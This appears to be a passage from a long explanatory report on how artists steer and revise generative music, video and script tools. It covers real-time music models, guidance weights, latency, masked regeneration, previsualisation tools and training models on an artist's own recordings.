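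The music changes gradually even when the player moves a slider suddenly, because the last ten seconds of music influence what comes next. The Lyria Team tested this with 128 pairs of prompts, such as "Accordion" and "Minimal Techno", moving from one to the other in steps over a minute. The output followed the changing blend but kept some traces of the first prompt at the end. The team considers this history an expressive part of performance. A player who wants a clean break can clear the history in MusicFX DJ.

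These controls are already enough for some live performances. In 2025 the musician Toro y Moi used a physical controller to improvise with Lyria RealTime on stage before the keynote of Google's I/O conference. Magenta compares this to a DJ set, which is fair because the performer decides the mixture and how it changes, but few of the individual notes.

### Making the model follow an input more closely

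Classifier-free guidance does what turning up all the sliders cannot. At each prediction, the software runs the model once with the player's input and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

guided score = (1 + w) × score with input − w × score without input

The guidance weight, w, sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one leading to a flute sound and the other to a piano sound. With the prompt "flute", the model gives them scores of 2 and 1. Without a prompt, it gives both a score of 1. At w = 1, the flute's guided score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the piano's is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. At a temperature of 1, the chances are:

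| Guidance weight w | Flute score | Piano score | Chance of the flute token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 98% |

Magenta RealTime 2 has separate guidance weights for style, notes and drums, so a player can make the model follow the chords closely and the style more loosely.

Strong guidance has drawbacks. In the example, a weight of 3 almost rules out the piano, which might have been the happy accident the player was hoping for. Strong guidance can also damage the sound. In *Live Music Diffusion Models*, Novack, Brade and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in several steps. When they cut the number of steps to make generation fast enough for live use, ordinary guidance caused severe distortion, so they had to adapt the method.

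### From two-second chunks to 40-millisecond frames

Magenta RealTime reads the player's settings once per chunk, so a slider change can wait up to two seconds to be read. The software then has to generate the music and send it to the speakers. Magenta puts the total delay at about three seconds. Magenta advertised a maximum of two seconds for Lyria RealTime, but the Lyria Team writes that prompt changes may take two seconds or more to take effect in both models.

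Magenta RealTime 2 generates one frame at a time and reads the settings at every frame. It generates 25 frames a second, so a changed setting is read within 40 milliseconds. Computing the tokens, decoding them and buffering the audio bring the total delay to about 200 milliseconds.

At 120 beats per minute, a three-second delay lasts six beats, or a bar and a half in 4/4 time, while a 0.2-second delay lasts 0.4 of a beat. A player can prepare a change of mood with the longer delay but has to guess when it will be heard. The shorter delay lets the player hear a new chord within the same beat and react to it.

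The engineers originally used long chunks so that the encoder had to run only once every two seconds, which helped the model keep up with playback. The new version has no encoder. It stores its calculations for recent frames, reuses them for the next frame and deletes the oldest. Deleting the first calculations made the music deteriorate badly, so the engineers added a learned replacement for them that is never deleted. They also cut the tokens per frame from 16 to 12, so the model needs to generate only 300 tokens a second.

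The first version of Magenta RealTime needed a powerful graphics card or one of Google's own AI chips. According to Magenta, the full version of Magenta RealTime 2 needs a MacBook with at least an M3 Pro or M2 Max processor to play in real time, while any MacBook with an Apple chip can run a version about a tenth of the size. Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RealTime 2* lists the weights under a Creative Commons licence, so musicians could keep using their existing copies even if the company lost interest in the model.

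### Why the player cannot trigger the drums

Magenta trained the new model on the timing of drum hits, which it extracted from the training recordings with transcription software. The model learned to respond to this timing, so in principle a player could have tapped out a rhythm and heard it as drums. But Magenta judged direct control infeasible because the total response time was too long.

At 120 beats per minute, a sixteenth note lasts 0.125 seconds, so a drum hit that arrives 0.2 seconds late is more than a sixteenth note behind. That delay can be acceptable in a slow string chord, but a drum hit is nearly all attack, so a late one sounds out of time. Magenta kept the drum input only as a switch, which either lets the model add drums whenever they suit the style or keeps them out. The switch is still useful to someone who already has a drummer or a drum track, but it gives far less control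 than the training had made possible.

### Choosing how much to leave to the model

Keyboard control works through a grid with 128 rows, one for each MIDI pitch, and a new column for every frame. Each cell can mark a note as off, starting, continuing, or just on. The last option doesn't specify when the note starts, and Magenta uses it for a mode called Auto-Strum.

When a player holds the notes C, E and G for two seconds, or 50 frames, with Auto-Strum on, the software marks all three notes as "on" throughout, and the model may strum them, repeat them or play them one after another. With Auto-Strum off, the software marks the first frame as the start and the other 49 as continuation, so the model should play the chord once, at the start.

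The player can also decide how the software treats the other 125 pitches. If it marks them "off", the model should play only C, E and G. If it masks them, leaving them unspecified, the model may add harmonies and ornaments.

| Auto-Strum | Other pitches | The player sets | The model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Masked | Notes that should sound | Rhythm and extra notes |
| On | Off | All the notes | Rhythm |
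| Off | Masked | Some notes and their timing | Extra notes |
| Off | Off | All the notes and their timing | Tone and expression |

This works because the engineers hid random parts of the instructions during training, so the model learned to follow whatever instructions remained and fill in the rest plausibly. The mask here covers instructions that the player prefers not to give, whereas in Krol and colleagues' variation tool it covered notes that the musician wanted the model to rewrite.

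Even the strictest setting leaves much to the model. The grid does not record how hard the player strikes a key, so a pianist cannot use it to make one note of a chord louder than another. Magenta describes the timing as exact, and the spacing between notes can match the player's, but the notes are subject to the same delay as everything else and arrive about 0.2 seconds late.

Magenta trained this control on about 71,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. Software identified the notes in each recording, so the model may also have learned from any notes the software got wrong.

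Lyria RealTime follows settings such as tempo, brightness and density more loosely. Before generating each chunk, the model predicts values for them, and the player's settings shift the scores it gives to possible values. A high density setting therefore makes busy music more likely but does not guarantee it. The Lyria Team chose this approach because players can ask for combinations that were very rare in the training music, and following them exactly can make the output worse. The developers decided how much control the player gives up for better-sounding music.

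### Accompanying a live player

A player can also steer with an instrument or a voice. The first Magenta RealTime has an experimental feature called audio injection, which mixes the player's sound into the ten-second history that the model continues. The audience never hears this copy, but the model may repeat it, transform it or use its melody, harmony or loudness.

The delay is also a problem here. It came to several seconds in the Lyria Team's tests, so the player's sound was missing from about the last three of the ten seconds of history, the part that usually influences the model most. As an alternative, the team used sound from the previous repetition of a loop. This fills the gap, but the player has to keep to a fixed loop and plan one repetition ahead.

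Accompaniment is a harder version of this problem because the model's part has to fit what the other musician is playing at that moment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, studied how two design choices affect the result. One is how far the latest available input falls before or after the start of the accompaniment being generated. A live system has to work ahead, so its latest input is always somewhat old. If the equipment adds a delay of 0.15 seconds, which can vary by another 0.05, the model must predict at least 0.2 seconds ahead. An offline system can use music from later in the recording.

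The other choice is the length of each chunk. Long chunks protect against interruptions, because the computer can prepare the next one while the current one plays. But if a model predicts 0.1 seconds ahead in two-second chunks, the end of each chunk comes 2.1 seconds after the last input the model could use. A singer who changes chord in that time gets the wrong harmony.

Wu and colleagues trained models with many combinations of these settings on 145 hours of synthesised multi-instrument music. They scored how well each generated part fitted the others using a separate model trained for that purpose. With the shortest chunks, the results were:

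| Latest input available | Coherence score |
|---|---|
| 1 second before the accompaniment starts | 50.3 |
| At the moment it starts | 52.3 |
| 0.1 seconds after it starts | 55.0 |
| 1 second after it starts | 55.6 |
| *For comparison: parts from unrelated pieces* | 47.9 |
| *For comparison: the original part* | 61.3 |

Just 0.1 seconds of look-ahead brought most of the improvement, but a live system cannot have it. The researchers then replaced the correct input with music from a random piece. For models that predicted 0.2 seconds or more ahead, the score hardly changed. The music these models produced had almost nothing to do with the player, who therefore had almost no control over it. Longer chunks worsened results in the live settings.

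Karchkhadze and Dubnov (2026), in *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance*, connected a diffusion model to Max/MSP, a program many musicians use to build live set-ups. Their system can, for example, generate a bass part for a drummer. It generates the music in 1.5-second steps, each 1.5 seconds before it is due, so at 120 beats per minute a change in the drumming takes at least three beats to affect the bass.

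The model was too slow for shorter steps. With the musician in San Diego and the server in Paris, one cycle took 0.89 seconds, too long for a 0.75-second step. A faster version, trained to reach a similar result with less computation, took 0.50 seconds and could keep up, but the musical parts it generated fitted the music slightly less well. Quality fell for both versions as they had to predict further ahead.

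### Whether the trade-off is fixed

By mid-2026, researchers had evidence that the training method caused much of the problem. A model like Wu and colleagues' normally learns to predict the next token in a real recording from the correct tokens before it. On stage, it must continue from its own output, including its mistakes, so a slightly misplaced beat can disrupt everything that follows.

In *LiveBand*, Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026) trained a model without feeding it any previous accompaniment. The model receives the other musicians' sound and random noise, and a second network evaluates whether the whole sequence it produces sounds like a real part for that music. A small timing error then matters less than whether the part recovers and makes sense overall. Several of the researchers work at Sony's laboratory in Paris, which also produced BassNet.

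LiveBand predicts about 93 milliseconds ahead. On a gaming graphics card, generating and decoding a frame took 44 milliseconds on average, which leaves some time for the rest of the equipment. In a listening test with 19 completed sessions, people rated on a five-point scale how well the parts fitted the music. LiveBand averaged 3.4, the earlier model 2.2 and the original parts 4.1. The earlier model had an advantage because it did not have to predict ahead. LiveBand's sound was weaker, at 2.6 against 3.9 for the originals.

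Novack and colleagues also trained their diffusion models using a second network to evaluate longer stretches of output. Their accompaniment got worse as the model had to predict further ahead, but it stayed well above the level of random pairings. Two groups using different kinds of model reached the same conclusion, which makes it fairly convincing. The trade-off remains, but it is much milder than Wu and colleagues' results suggested.

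LiveBand's listeners judged recordings and did not play with the system, so the test shows that the parts fit but not whether a musician would feel accompanied. It is also unclear how many musicians want such a system. The musicians in Krol and colleagues' first workshop rejected an AI collaborator and asked for a tool that varied their own ideas.

Novack and colleagues also built a tool closer to that wish, called a "generative delay". It extracts features such as pitch and loudness from a short block of a musician's playing, then plays back a generated version with a different sound a fixed time later. Musicians have used echo effects for decades and know how to play against a regular repeat, so a delay that would ruin an accompaniment can become part of the music if its length is predictable. The system runs on a gaming laptop, and the researchers tried it with musicians from a fellowship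 programme.

### What the developers report about play-testing

The Lyria Team writes that "team members and partner musicians" tested many of the design choices by playing, to make the instrument expressive and engaging. This is sensible, since audio quality scores are a poor measure of how an instrument feels to play. The team thanks Jacob Collier, Ben Bloomberg and Fran Haincourt for feedback on MusicFX DJ. It also reports trying audio injection with guitar, piano and drum players, a producer and an electronic DJ. Some found it inspiring, and others too unpredictable.

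The paper does not state how many partner musicians there were, how the team chose them, whether it paid them or what they asked for. It also does not identify which design choices changed after a session or which requests the team turned down. It describes the procedure of only one user study, in which five music enthusiasts tried an existing interface.

Magenta's announcement of the second model describes no play-testing with musicians, although it promises performance tools made with a named collaborator, Manaswi Mishra. Musicians may well have asked the team for the shorter delay and the keyboard control, perhaps many times. Readers of Krol and colleagues' paper can match what musicians requested with what the researchers built. But for Auto-Strum and the drum switch, Magenta gives only the engineering reasons and doesn't mention whether any musician was involved in the decision.

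## How does an artist revise generated music, video or text part by part?

Live steering changes the music that comes next, but an artist who already has a result usually wants to keep most of it and change one part. A songwriter may like a clip except for two bars, and a director may like a shot except for the way a character turns. With only a prompt, they have to regenerate the whole clip or shot and hope the good parts come back. Developers have therefore built tools that restrict what the model may change, or that accept a melody, a sketch or a rough 3D scene as well as words.

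### Why one prompt gives weak control

A very large number of results can fit the same prompt, and the model produces one of them partly by chance. For example, if a bar of "a slow, sad piano melody in A minor" has eight eighth-note positions, each filled by one of the scale's seven notes or a rest, there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ways to fill it, and a great many would fit the description. Raising the guidance weight makes a model follow its prompt more closely, but adds no information about which melody the artist has in mind.

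A longer prompt narrows the set of possible outputs, but words suit some decisions better than others. It is easy to ask for a cello, but much harder to describe one that enters half a beat late, swells over two bars and stops just before the singer breathes. A musician could hum that part faster than they could write it down. A prompt also usually applies to the whole clip. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that a songwriter can use it to request a chorus or bring back a theme, but can hardly set when either one starts.

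A model's output can also fail to match the prompt. In *PAGURI*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2024) had 24 people, mostly students, write 304 prompts for the music model AudioLDM2. One participant asked for a "daft punk style song" and got something closer to punk rock. The prompt "linkin park" produced sounds of nature. Participants wanted more control, such as the ability to change only one section of a track.

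The same group then studied music producers in *AI-Assisted Music Production* (Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues, 2025). Seventeen producers each spent an hour making a track in their usual software with help from MusicGen, which generates music from text. They could set the prompt, the clip length and the model size, and could split the result into drums, bass, guitar, piano and everything else. Several said the music did not match what they had in mind. Tempo, key and beat caused most of the trouble when they tried to fit a clip into a track. One producer wanted a solo marimba but got other instruments mixed in. Another was frustrated at not being able to modify the results, and a third suggested a second prompt for "changing only a part" of a clip.

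Some producers made good use of the mismatch. One reshaped an unsuitable clip in GarageBand and found a new direction for the piece, and 16 of the 17 would use the tool when looking for ideas. Ronchini and colleagues ask whether this helps artists explore or steers them away from what they wanted to make. Both seem to have happened, depending on how definite the producer's idea was at the start.

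The researchers chose an open model from 2023 so that others could repeat the study, and they left out its melody input. Newer models may well keep better time, but the producers still could not have changed part of a clip, because the interface didn't allow it.

Commercial products have had similar limits. In *MusGU+*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues (2026) scored ten music generators from their documentation and interfaces, without testing them with musicians. They placed Suno and Udio last for controllability because the two systems' controls applied to the whole output. The ranking seems a little harsh on Suno, whose Studio already let subscribers regenerate a single part in 2025. By September 2026, Suno was also advertising editing tools in version 6.

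### Regenerating a masked region

The most direct remedy is a mask like the one in Krol and colleagues' variation tool, marking what the model may replace in a recording, picture or text. The artist supplies the existing work, the mask and usually a new prompt. For music, the result is

yᵢ = mᵢgᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is frame i of the original, gᵢ is the newly generated frame and yᵢ is the frame in the revised clip. The mask value mᵢ is 1 where the artist wants new music and 0 everywhere else.

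Suppose an artist wants to redo seconds 12 to 16 of a 30-second clip that has 25 frames a second, or 750 in all. Counting from zero, the mask is 1 for frames 300 to 399.

| Time | Frame | Mask | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 250 | 0 | 0 × g₂₅₀ + 1 × x₂₅₀ | Original |
| 14 seconds | 350 | 1 | 1 × g₃₅₀ + 0 × x₃₅₀ | New |
| 20 seconds | 500 | 0 | 0 × g₅₀₀ + 1 × x₅₀₀ | Original |

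The model replaces 100 frames and the other 650, about 87% of the clip, stay as they were.

The model generates four seconds of new frames to fit the 12 seconds before them and the 14 seconds after, unlike a clip pasted in from another song. A diffusion model can do this by filling the gap with noise and removing the noise in steps. After each step, the software puts the original frames back around the gap, with a matching amount of noise added, so that the next step takes the surrounding music into account. This is harder for a model that only predicts forwards, because it has no access to the music after the gap. Researchers had to train MusicGen further to give it this ability.

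The new bars can still be wrong, because the prompt for them is as vague as any other. The join may be audible, so software often uses mask values between 0 and 1 to fade between the old and new audio. A mask over time covers every instrument, so to replace only the drums between seconds 12 and 16, the artist needs them on a separate track, called a stem. Some models generate stems from the start. Otherwise the artist has to split the finished recording, and producers in Ronchini and colleagues' study complained of noise and missing sounds when they did that.

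Masks are little use for a request such as "keep the melody but play it on a trumpet", since the melody and the instrument occupy the same seconds. Inversion, a method described by Modrzejewski and colleagues, can help. The software works backwards from the recording to the noise from which a diffusion model would have produced it, then runs the model forwards with a new prompt. Much of the original survives because the starting point is the same. However, errors build up in both directions, so the melody may change along with the instrument. Researchers use different measures of what an edit preserves, so it is hard to tell which method preserves the original best.

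### Extending a clip

Extension uses the same idea, with the mask covering an empty stretch after the end of a clip. The artist supplies the clip, and the model continues it. Udio generates about 30 seconds at a time, so a three-minute song takes a first clip and five extensions. Google's Music AI Sandbox can also extend clips.

The artist can stop and choose at every join, which gives more control than generating three minutes at once. But each extension builds on everything before it, including the mistakes. If the songwriter later replaces the second clip, the four clips after it still continue the old version. A long song can also exceed what the model can process at once. YuE, an open model that generates up to five minutes of music, can take in only about 163 seconds, so it generates the end of a long song without access to the beginning.

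### Guiding the model with a melody or chords

Artists can avoid some of the difficulty of describing music in words by supplying music instead. One version of MusicGen accepts a melody as a chromagram, which records how strongly each of the twelve notes from C to B sounds at each moment, regardless of octave. If someone hums C, E and G for a second each, the chromagram is strongest at C, then E, then G. With the prompt "brass band", the model generates a brass band playing roughly that tune. Because the chromagram leaves out the octave, a melody that rises from E to G can instead fall to a lower G in the generated version.

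Lan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *MusiConGen*, trained MusicGen further to follow a given rhythm and chord sequence. In a listening test with 23 people, most of them musically trained, it followed the chords better than two other versions of MusicGen, but not as well as a real recording. It matched the text prompts less well than one of those versions. Lan and colleagues suspect that adding control over rhythm and chords weakened control through text. An artist who asks for funk over a particular chord progression may therefore get the right chords but music that sounds less like funk.

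Because MusicGen's weights are open, other researchers have been able to add drum controls and make it follow editing instructions, in some cases by training a small add-on and leaving the model unchanged.

Sketch2Sound, another system that Modrzejewski and colleagues cover, lets an artist guide the output without a finished piece of music. The artist can imitate the sound they want with their voice or draw a curve showing how it should change.

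### Blocking a scene in rough 3D

Filmmakers often make a rough version of a scene before shooting it, to test the timing and the camera angles. This is called previsualisation. In *PrevizWhiz* (2026), Hu, Brudy and colleagues at the software company Autodesk and the University of Virginia describe a tool that uses such a version to guide image and video models. It offers three levels of control over movement:

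| Level | What the filmmaker supplies | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3D blocking | Positions and paths for the camera and for figures that slide along without moving their limbs | Nothing yet |
| Stylised motion | The same, plus a restyled still image and a description | Walking and other body movement, in the chosen style |
| Control-video motion | The same, plus a video of people performing the action | The characters' appearance and any movement the video does not specify |

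At the most detailed level, the software reduces the reference video to moving skeletons and depth information, so a director can film a friend shrugging and apply the shrug to a character who looks nothing like the friend.

A separate control sets how closely a restyled image follows the 3D scene. It has four settings: Strict, Faithful, Flexible and Loose. The model normally changes the image in 20 steps. Strict skips five, so more of the original colour and layout is kept, while Faithful skips only one. Flexible runs all 20 and keeps the layout but not the colours. Loose also weakens the signal that holds objects in place, so the layout can change.

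Ten film and 3D professionals tried the tool on two prepared scenes. Seven preferred Faithful, and one of them liked that it "keeps the possibilities open for surprises". Participants rated their creative control fairly high, but were divided on whether the results matched what they had imagined. An animator noted that animation often needs exaggerated movement, which a video of a real person does not provide. Another participant thought AI was still too hard to control for paid work, saying "We don't dare promise clients".

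That participant also feared that clients would cut budgets once they knew AI could do part of the job, and another thought that full automation would leave people like her unemployed. A maker of short dramas was more hopeful, because small teams could attempt films they could not otherwise afford. Better controls do not settle this disagreement, because a producer has less reason to hire several people if one person can direct every movement in a scene.

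### Drawing a path on a map

Map2Video combines blocking with masks. The filmmaker picks a real place on a map, chooses a street-level photograph, draws a path for a character and sets how the camera pans, tilts and zooms. The software turns the path into a moving mask, and the model generates the character inside it while the street around it stays the same.

Jo, Sakashita and colleagues (2026) compared *Map2Video* with a more conventional tool in which filmmakers supplied a starting image and described the rest in words. Both tools used the same generation models, so differences in the results reflect how filmmakers gave their instructions. Twelve filmmakers used both to recreate three filmed shots and then to make clips of their own. They rated their creative control at 5.92 out of 7 with Map2Video and 2.50 with the other tool. In the recreated shots, the median error in camera direction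 was about 4 degrees with Map2Video and nearly 16 with the other tool.

The benefits were less clear when the filmmakers invented their own scenes. Map2Video saved them no time, and they generated more videos per task with it, 5.75 against 3.68. Jumps and somersaults often failed, as did combined actions such as a squid rolling and then exploding. The mask set where the subject went, but the filmmakers still had to describe its actions in words. Clips were also limited to five seconds.

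Several participants said using the map felt more like directing than generating. One had given up sooner with the conventional tool because each attempt took a lot of effort and the result was uncertain. Another said its unpredictability had encouraged them to try more variations.

### Deciding what the model may invent

Some video models can re-render a filmed shot from a different camera path. If the camera recorded an actor only from the side, a new view from the front will contain a face the model made up. In *Hybrid Cinematography*, Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows filmmakers where this will happen before they generate anything, preferably while they are still on set.

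The software builds a rough 3D model of what the camera recorded and compares it with the new camera path. It looks for surfaces the camera never filmed from a suitable angle, details it filmed too coarsely, and moments of the actor's performance it missed from the new viewpoint. The artist can then set a slider, λ, anywhere from 0 (the original camera path) to 1 (the new one). If the original camera stood still and the new path swings 40 degrees around the actor, λ = 0.5 gives a swing of about 20 degrees and usually leaves less for the model to generate.

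The filmmaker can change the path, film more, or accept what the tool invented. More footage can fill in a missing piece of wall, but it cannot recover the expression an actor had a few minutes earlier.

None of the seven experienced filmmakers in the study would leave the performer to the model. One wanted "nothing to be hallucinated on the face", and another objected to false emotions. Some also protected important props, dressed sets and on-screen text. They were more willing to let the model generate walls and other background, although one adjusted the camera path 25 times to keep a generated wall mostly out of view. The producers in Ronchini and colleagues' study often welcomed surprises, but they were looking for musical ideas and had no actor's performance to protect.

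The filmmakers' median comfort with the technology rose from 4 to 6 out of 7, though one also became more cautious about AI shots because the tool had shown him how to avoid invented content. These ratings come from sessions of an hour or less, with no other tool for comparison. The software shows where the model will have to invent content but does not predict how good it will look. One participant pointed out that the tool helps most on set if the crew already knows which camera move it will want later, and crews often decide that during editing.

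### Editing in stages

A model can also generate a plan first, which the artist can change before the model produces the finished work. An early example is Dramatron, DeepMind's tool for scriptwriters, which Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues described in *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022). The writer entered a log line, a summary of the story in a sentence or two. The model used this to generate a title, characters and a plot divided into scenes, then location descriptions, and finally the dialogue for each scene.

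The writer could rewrite or regenerate the text at every level. If the outline has two sisters reconcile in scene four, for example, a writer who wants them to part for good can change that line, and the model will then generate dialogue for a parting. Rewriting only the dialogue is riskier, because the outline for scene five may still depend on the reconciliation.

Fifteen theatre and film professionals who wrote with Dramatron found it useful for ideas and for building a fictional world, but criticised its scripts as formulaic and its characters as stereotyped. Editing the plot let them control what happened in a scene, but the dialogue could still be flat.

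The stages had a technical purpose too, since the language models of 2022 could take in only a few pages at once. Later models can take in a whole script, so writers can work on any part of it in an ordinary chat. In October 2024 OpenAI added an editor called canvas to ChatGPT, which let writers highlight a passage and ask for changes to it. An outline is still useful because ten lines of plot are much quicker to check than a hundred pages of dialogue.

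Similar plans now exist for music. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe MusicLayout, which first generates a timeline of sections, repetitions and arrangement, and MusicWeaver, whose plan also records where a motif returns. With a plan like this, a songwriter can move the chorus without describing the change in a prompt. But the model must then turn the new plan into sound, and may change details the songwriter liked.

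CineAssist, a video tool built by He and colleagues, starts with the effect the creator wants. They built it after filmmakers told them that models could follow camera instructions without capturing their purpose. One filmmaker said AI "does not understand what a push-in means in this particular scene". In their main example, a creator typed "Make the character feel lonely" and answered questions about the kind of loneliness and the pace of the shot. The software turned the answers into a written brief. After the creator confirmed the brief, the software proposed several ways to film the shot.

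The creator picked a fairly close shot at eye level, then moved the camera back and up in a 3D editor until the character looked small in the room. A note in the editor said that moving back would strengthen the impression of solitude. The creator chose the emotion, the suggested shot and the final camera position. The software suggested that shot and explained the effect of changing it, and the video model generated the finished pictures.

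Thirty people compared 15 pairs of videos, and more than four-fifths of their answers favoured CineAssist over the same video model given only the original request. This is good evidence for the software's camera choices but little evidence about creative control, because the raters judged finished clips and did not make any. The software bases its choices on 1,436 clips, largely from prize-winning and popular films, so a creator who follows its advice may film loneliness in the usual way. He and colleagues accept that a technique's meaning varies by genre and culture.

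Songwriters can work in even smaller steps with HearMe, a web and mobile app from Georgia Tech's Robotic Musicianship lab, according to the university's *Finding the Right Note* (November 2026). Gil Weinberg, who leads the lab, sums up its approach as "Music should be played, not prompted." Users play, sing and write their own lyrics, and the app suggests synonyms, antonyms and rhymes line by line. They can change a word or a line while the voice's tone and the accompaniment stay the same.

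Weinberg made an album with HearMe, and wrote and sang lyrics for the first time. That is encouraging, but Weinberg is a lifelong musician whose own lab built the app, and Georgia Tech reports no user study. HearMe also takes more effort to use than a song generator, which suits people who want to learn songwriting but may put off those who only want a song.

### Revising two bars of a song

This invented example combines several of these methods. A songwriter has a 30-second clip at 120 beats per minute in 4/4 time, so each bar lasts two seconds. The chorus starts at bar 9, or second 16, but has little impact because the two bars before it are just as loud. Those bars run from second 12 to second 16, the same stretch as in the masking example.

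| Step | What the artist decided | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Bars 7 and 8 are too loud and busy | The original bars |
| Set the mask | Replace seconds 12 to 16 and keep the rest | Nothing |
| Guide the new bars | The chords F and G, a hummed melody, a new line of lyrics and the prompt "quiet strings, no drums" | Nothing |
| Generate | Make four versions | The string parts, the phrasing of the words and, in version three, an extra cello tune |
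| Choose | Keep version three because of the cello | Nothing |
| Correct the ending | The last note clashes with the chorus, so mask seconds 15 to 16 and try again | A new final second |

The cello tune is the hardest part to credit to either the songwriter or the model. The model added it without being asked, and the songwriter kept it after hearing three versions without it. Copyright law has its own test for whether a choice like that counts as authorship. The songwriter could accept or reject the tune but had no control over its notes. To move it half a beat later without affecting the voice, they would need the cello on its own stem or would have to play the part themselves.

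## How can a tool be fitted to one artist's material and taste?

Weighted prompts, masks and hummed melodies shape only the piece being made. They don't change the model, so a songwriter who wants quiet strings has to ask for them again in the next song. To adapt a tool more permanently, artists can demonstrate what it should do, train it on their own recordings or images, or have it learn from the outputs they choose.

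### Teaching an instrument by example

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a small model on a few examples, tries it out, and corrects it by adding more. *A Meta-Instrument for Interactive, On-the-Fly Machine Learning* (Fiebrink, Trueman and Cook, 2009) introduced a musical tool of this kind called Wekinator. It connects a performer's gestures, picked up by a webcam or motion sensor for instance, to the settings of a synthesiser, but does not compose or make sound itself.

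A performer could instead program a rule for each movement, but Caramiaux and Donnarumma consider this unworkable for complex movement because performers know how to move without being able to explain it in words or code. Ehn noticed the same about the graphic workers in UTOPIA. With Wekinator, the performer makes a gesture and picks the sound that should go with it.

In an invented example, a sensor measures the tilt of a performer's hand from 0 to 1, and the performer wants a drone at low tilt and a bell at high tilt. They use nearest neighbour, one of Wekinator's simplest algorithms, which gives each new gesture the sound of the most similar training example.

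| Round | What the performer does | Examples so far | Where drone changes to bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records one example of each sound | Drone at 0.1, bell at 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Tilts to 0.4, expects the bell, hears the drone and adds an example | The same, plus bell at 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Relaxes the hand at 0.3, sets off the bell by accident and adds an example | The same, plus drone at 0.3 | 0.35 |

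The sound changes halfway between the closest drone and bell examples, so in the first round it changes at (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45. The first correction caused a new fault. The performer found it only by playing, and never had to work out that 0.35 was the right number.

In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) watched seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist go through such cycles. Retraining usually took a few seconds at most, and the students retrained about four times per task. The composers judged their models only by playing them. Wekinator could also estimate a model's accuracy automatically, but this estimate tended to rise as the cellist's own rating fell in four of the six tasks where the researchers could compare them. One early training set had the wrong label on every example of one bow position, so the model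 learned the error and was useless despite its high score.

When one model kept confusing two bouncing bow strokes, the cellist realised that her technique made them too similar. After she changed it, the model improved and the cello sounded better.

For continuous control, Wekinator uses neural networks, which also produce settings for gestures between the examples. The composers typically chose a few sounds they liked, tied each to a gesture, and then explored the gestures in between. They valued the surprises they found there, and some added examples just to make the instrument more complicated.

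### Eight years with one instrument

The composer and performer Laetitia Sonami has used Wekinator since 2012 for the Spring Spyre, an instrument with three thin springs attached to audio pickups. Software takes 18 measurements from the springs' vibrations, and Wekinator's networks turn these into synthesiser settings. In *Reflections on Eight Years of Instrument Creation with Machine Learning* (Fiebrink and Sonami, 2020), Sonami describes going through hundreds of models before settling on the sounds for a piece.

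Sonami controls how predictable the instrument is by choosing the example sounds. If they are very different, the music moves unpredictably between them as the springs come to rest; with similar sounds, it only wavers slightly. On stage, Sonami can also freeze some of the measurements to stay near a sound worth keeping.

The collaboration changed the software too. Fiebrink had expected composers to need new learning algorithms, but improvements to the interface helped them most. At Sonami's prompting, Fiebrink made it easier to save and reload models, undo training and choose which spring affects which sound. Fiebrink writes that watching casual users in a workshop would never have revealed these needs, and short co-design studies can miss them for the same reason. Sonami also asked for a way to move a group of models between pieces together, a request that was still unmet in 2020.

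### Training on the artist's own recordings

Wekinator can learn how a cellist wants to control a synthesiser, but not what the cello sounds like. RAVE, a model from the Paris music research institute IRCAM, can learn the sound itself. Caillon and Esling (2021), in *RAVE*, describe two connected networks. An encoder compresses the sound into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from that list. The first stage of training makes this quantity as small as possible:

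loss = S(x, x̂) + β × D

S measures how different the rebuilt sound x̂ is from the original x. D measures how far the encoder's numbers differ from a standard bell-curve distribution, and keeping D small makes them orderly enough for a musician to explore by hand. The weight β sets the balance between the two. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed, and the decoder trains against another network that is trained to distinguish rebuilt sounds from real ones.

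If RAVE is trained only on cello recordings, its decoder learns only cello sounds, so someone who sings into the model gets something like a cello that follows the singing. Artists usually train RAVE from scratch rather than fine-tuning it, but the purpose is the same.

Many musicians could gather enough audio to train a model. IRCAM's *Tutorial* calls for at least an hour, and *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (2025) reports models trained on 4.5 hours of a saxophonist and 2 hours 50 minutes of a drummer. The *Tutorial* also specifies a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, though *RAVE*, ACIDS-IRCAM's software page for the project, lists versions that need between 5 and 32 GB. The training time is harder to accept, since IRCAM estimates three or four days for the first stage and four days to three weeks for the second.

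After that, the model is fast. Caillon and Esling's model ran 20 times faster than real time on a laptop, though it lost some quality. In a listening test with 33 people, most of them audio professionals, the string recordings it rebuilt scored 3.01 out of 5, while the originals scored 4.21.

The choice of recordings matters as much as the quantity. IRCAM recommends one instrument played in various styles, because a very mixed collection is hard for a model to learn and a very uniform one gives a model with little variety. An artist's collection may also include recordings of other people. In *RAVE modelling*, Vigliensoni describes a model trained on 4.5 hours of speech, including poetry read by friends and historical recordings with First Nations people from South America. The artist still has to ask everyone in the dataset for permission, which is easier when the dataset is small.

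Using the fitted tool also takes work. In *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026), the artist Nico García-Peguinho says that ordinary synthesisers come with displays and ways to save settings, but with models like RAVE "very often you have to build things yourself".

### Small additions to a large model

Large image and music models have too many parameters for most artists to retrain. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids the problem by leaving them as they are and training a small addition. As *Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)* (2026) explains, the software stores the new weights separately and applies them on top of the original model. For one table of parameters W, the adapted version is

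W′ = W + BA

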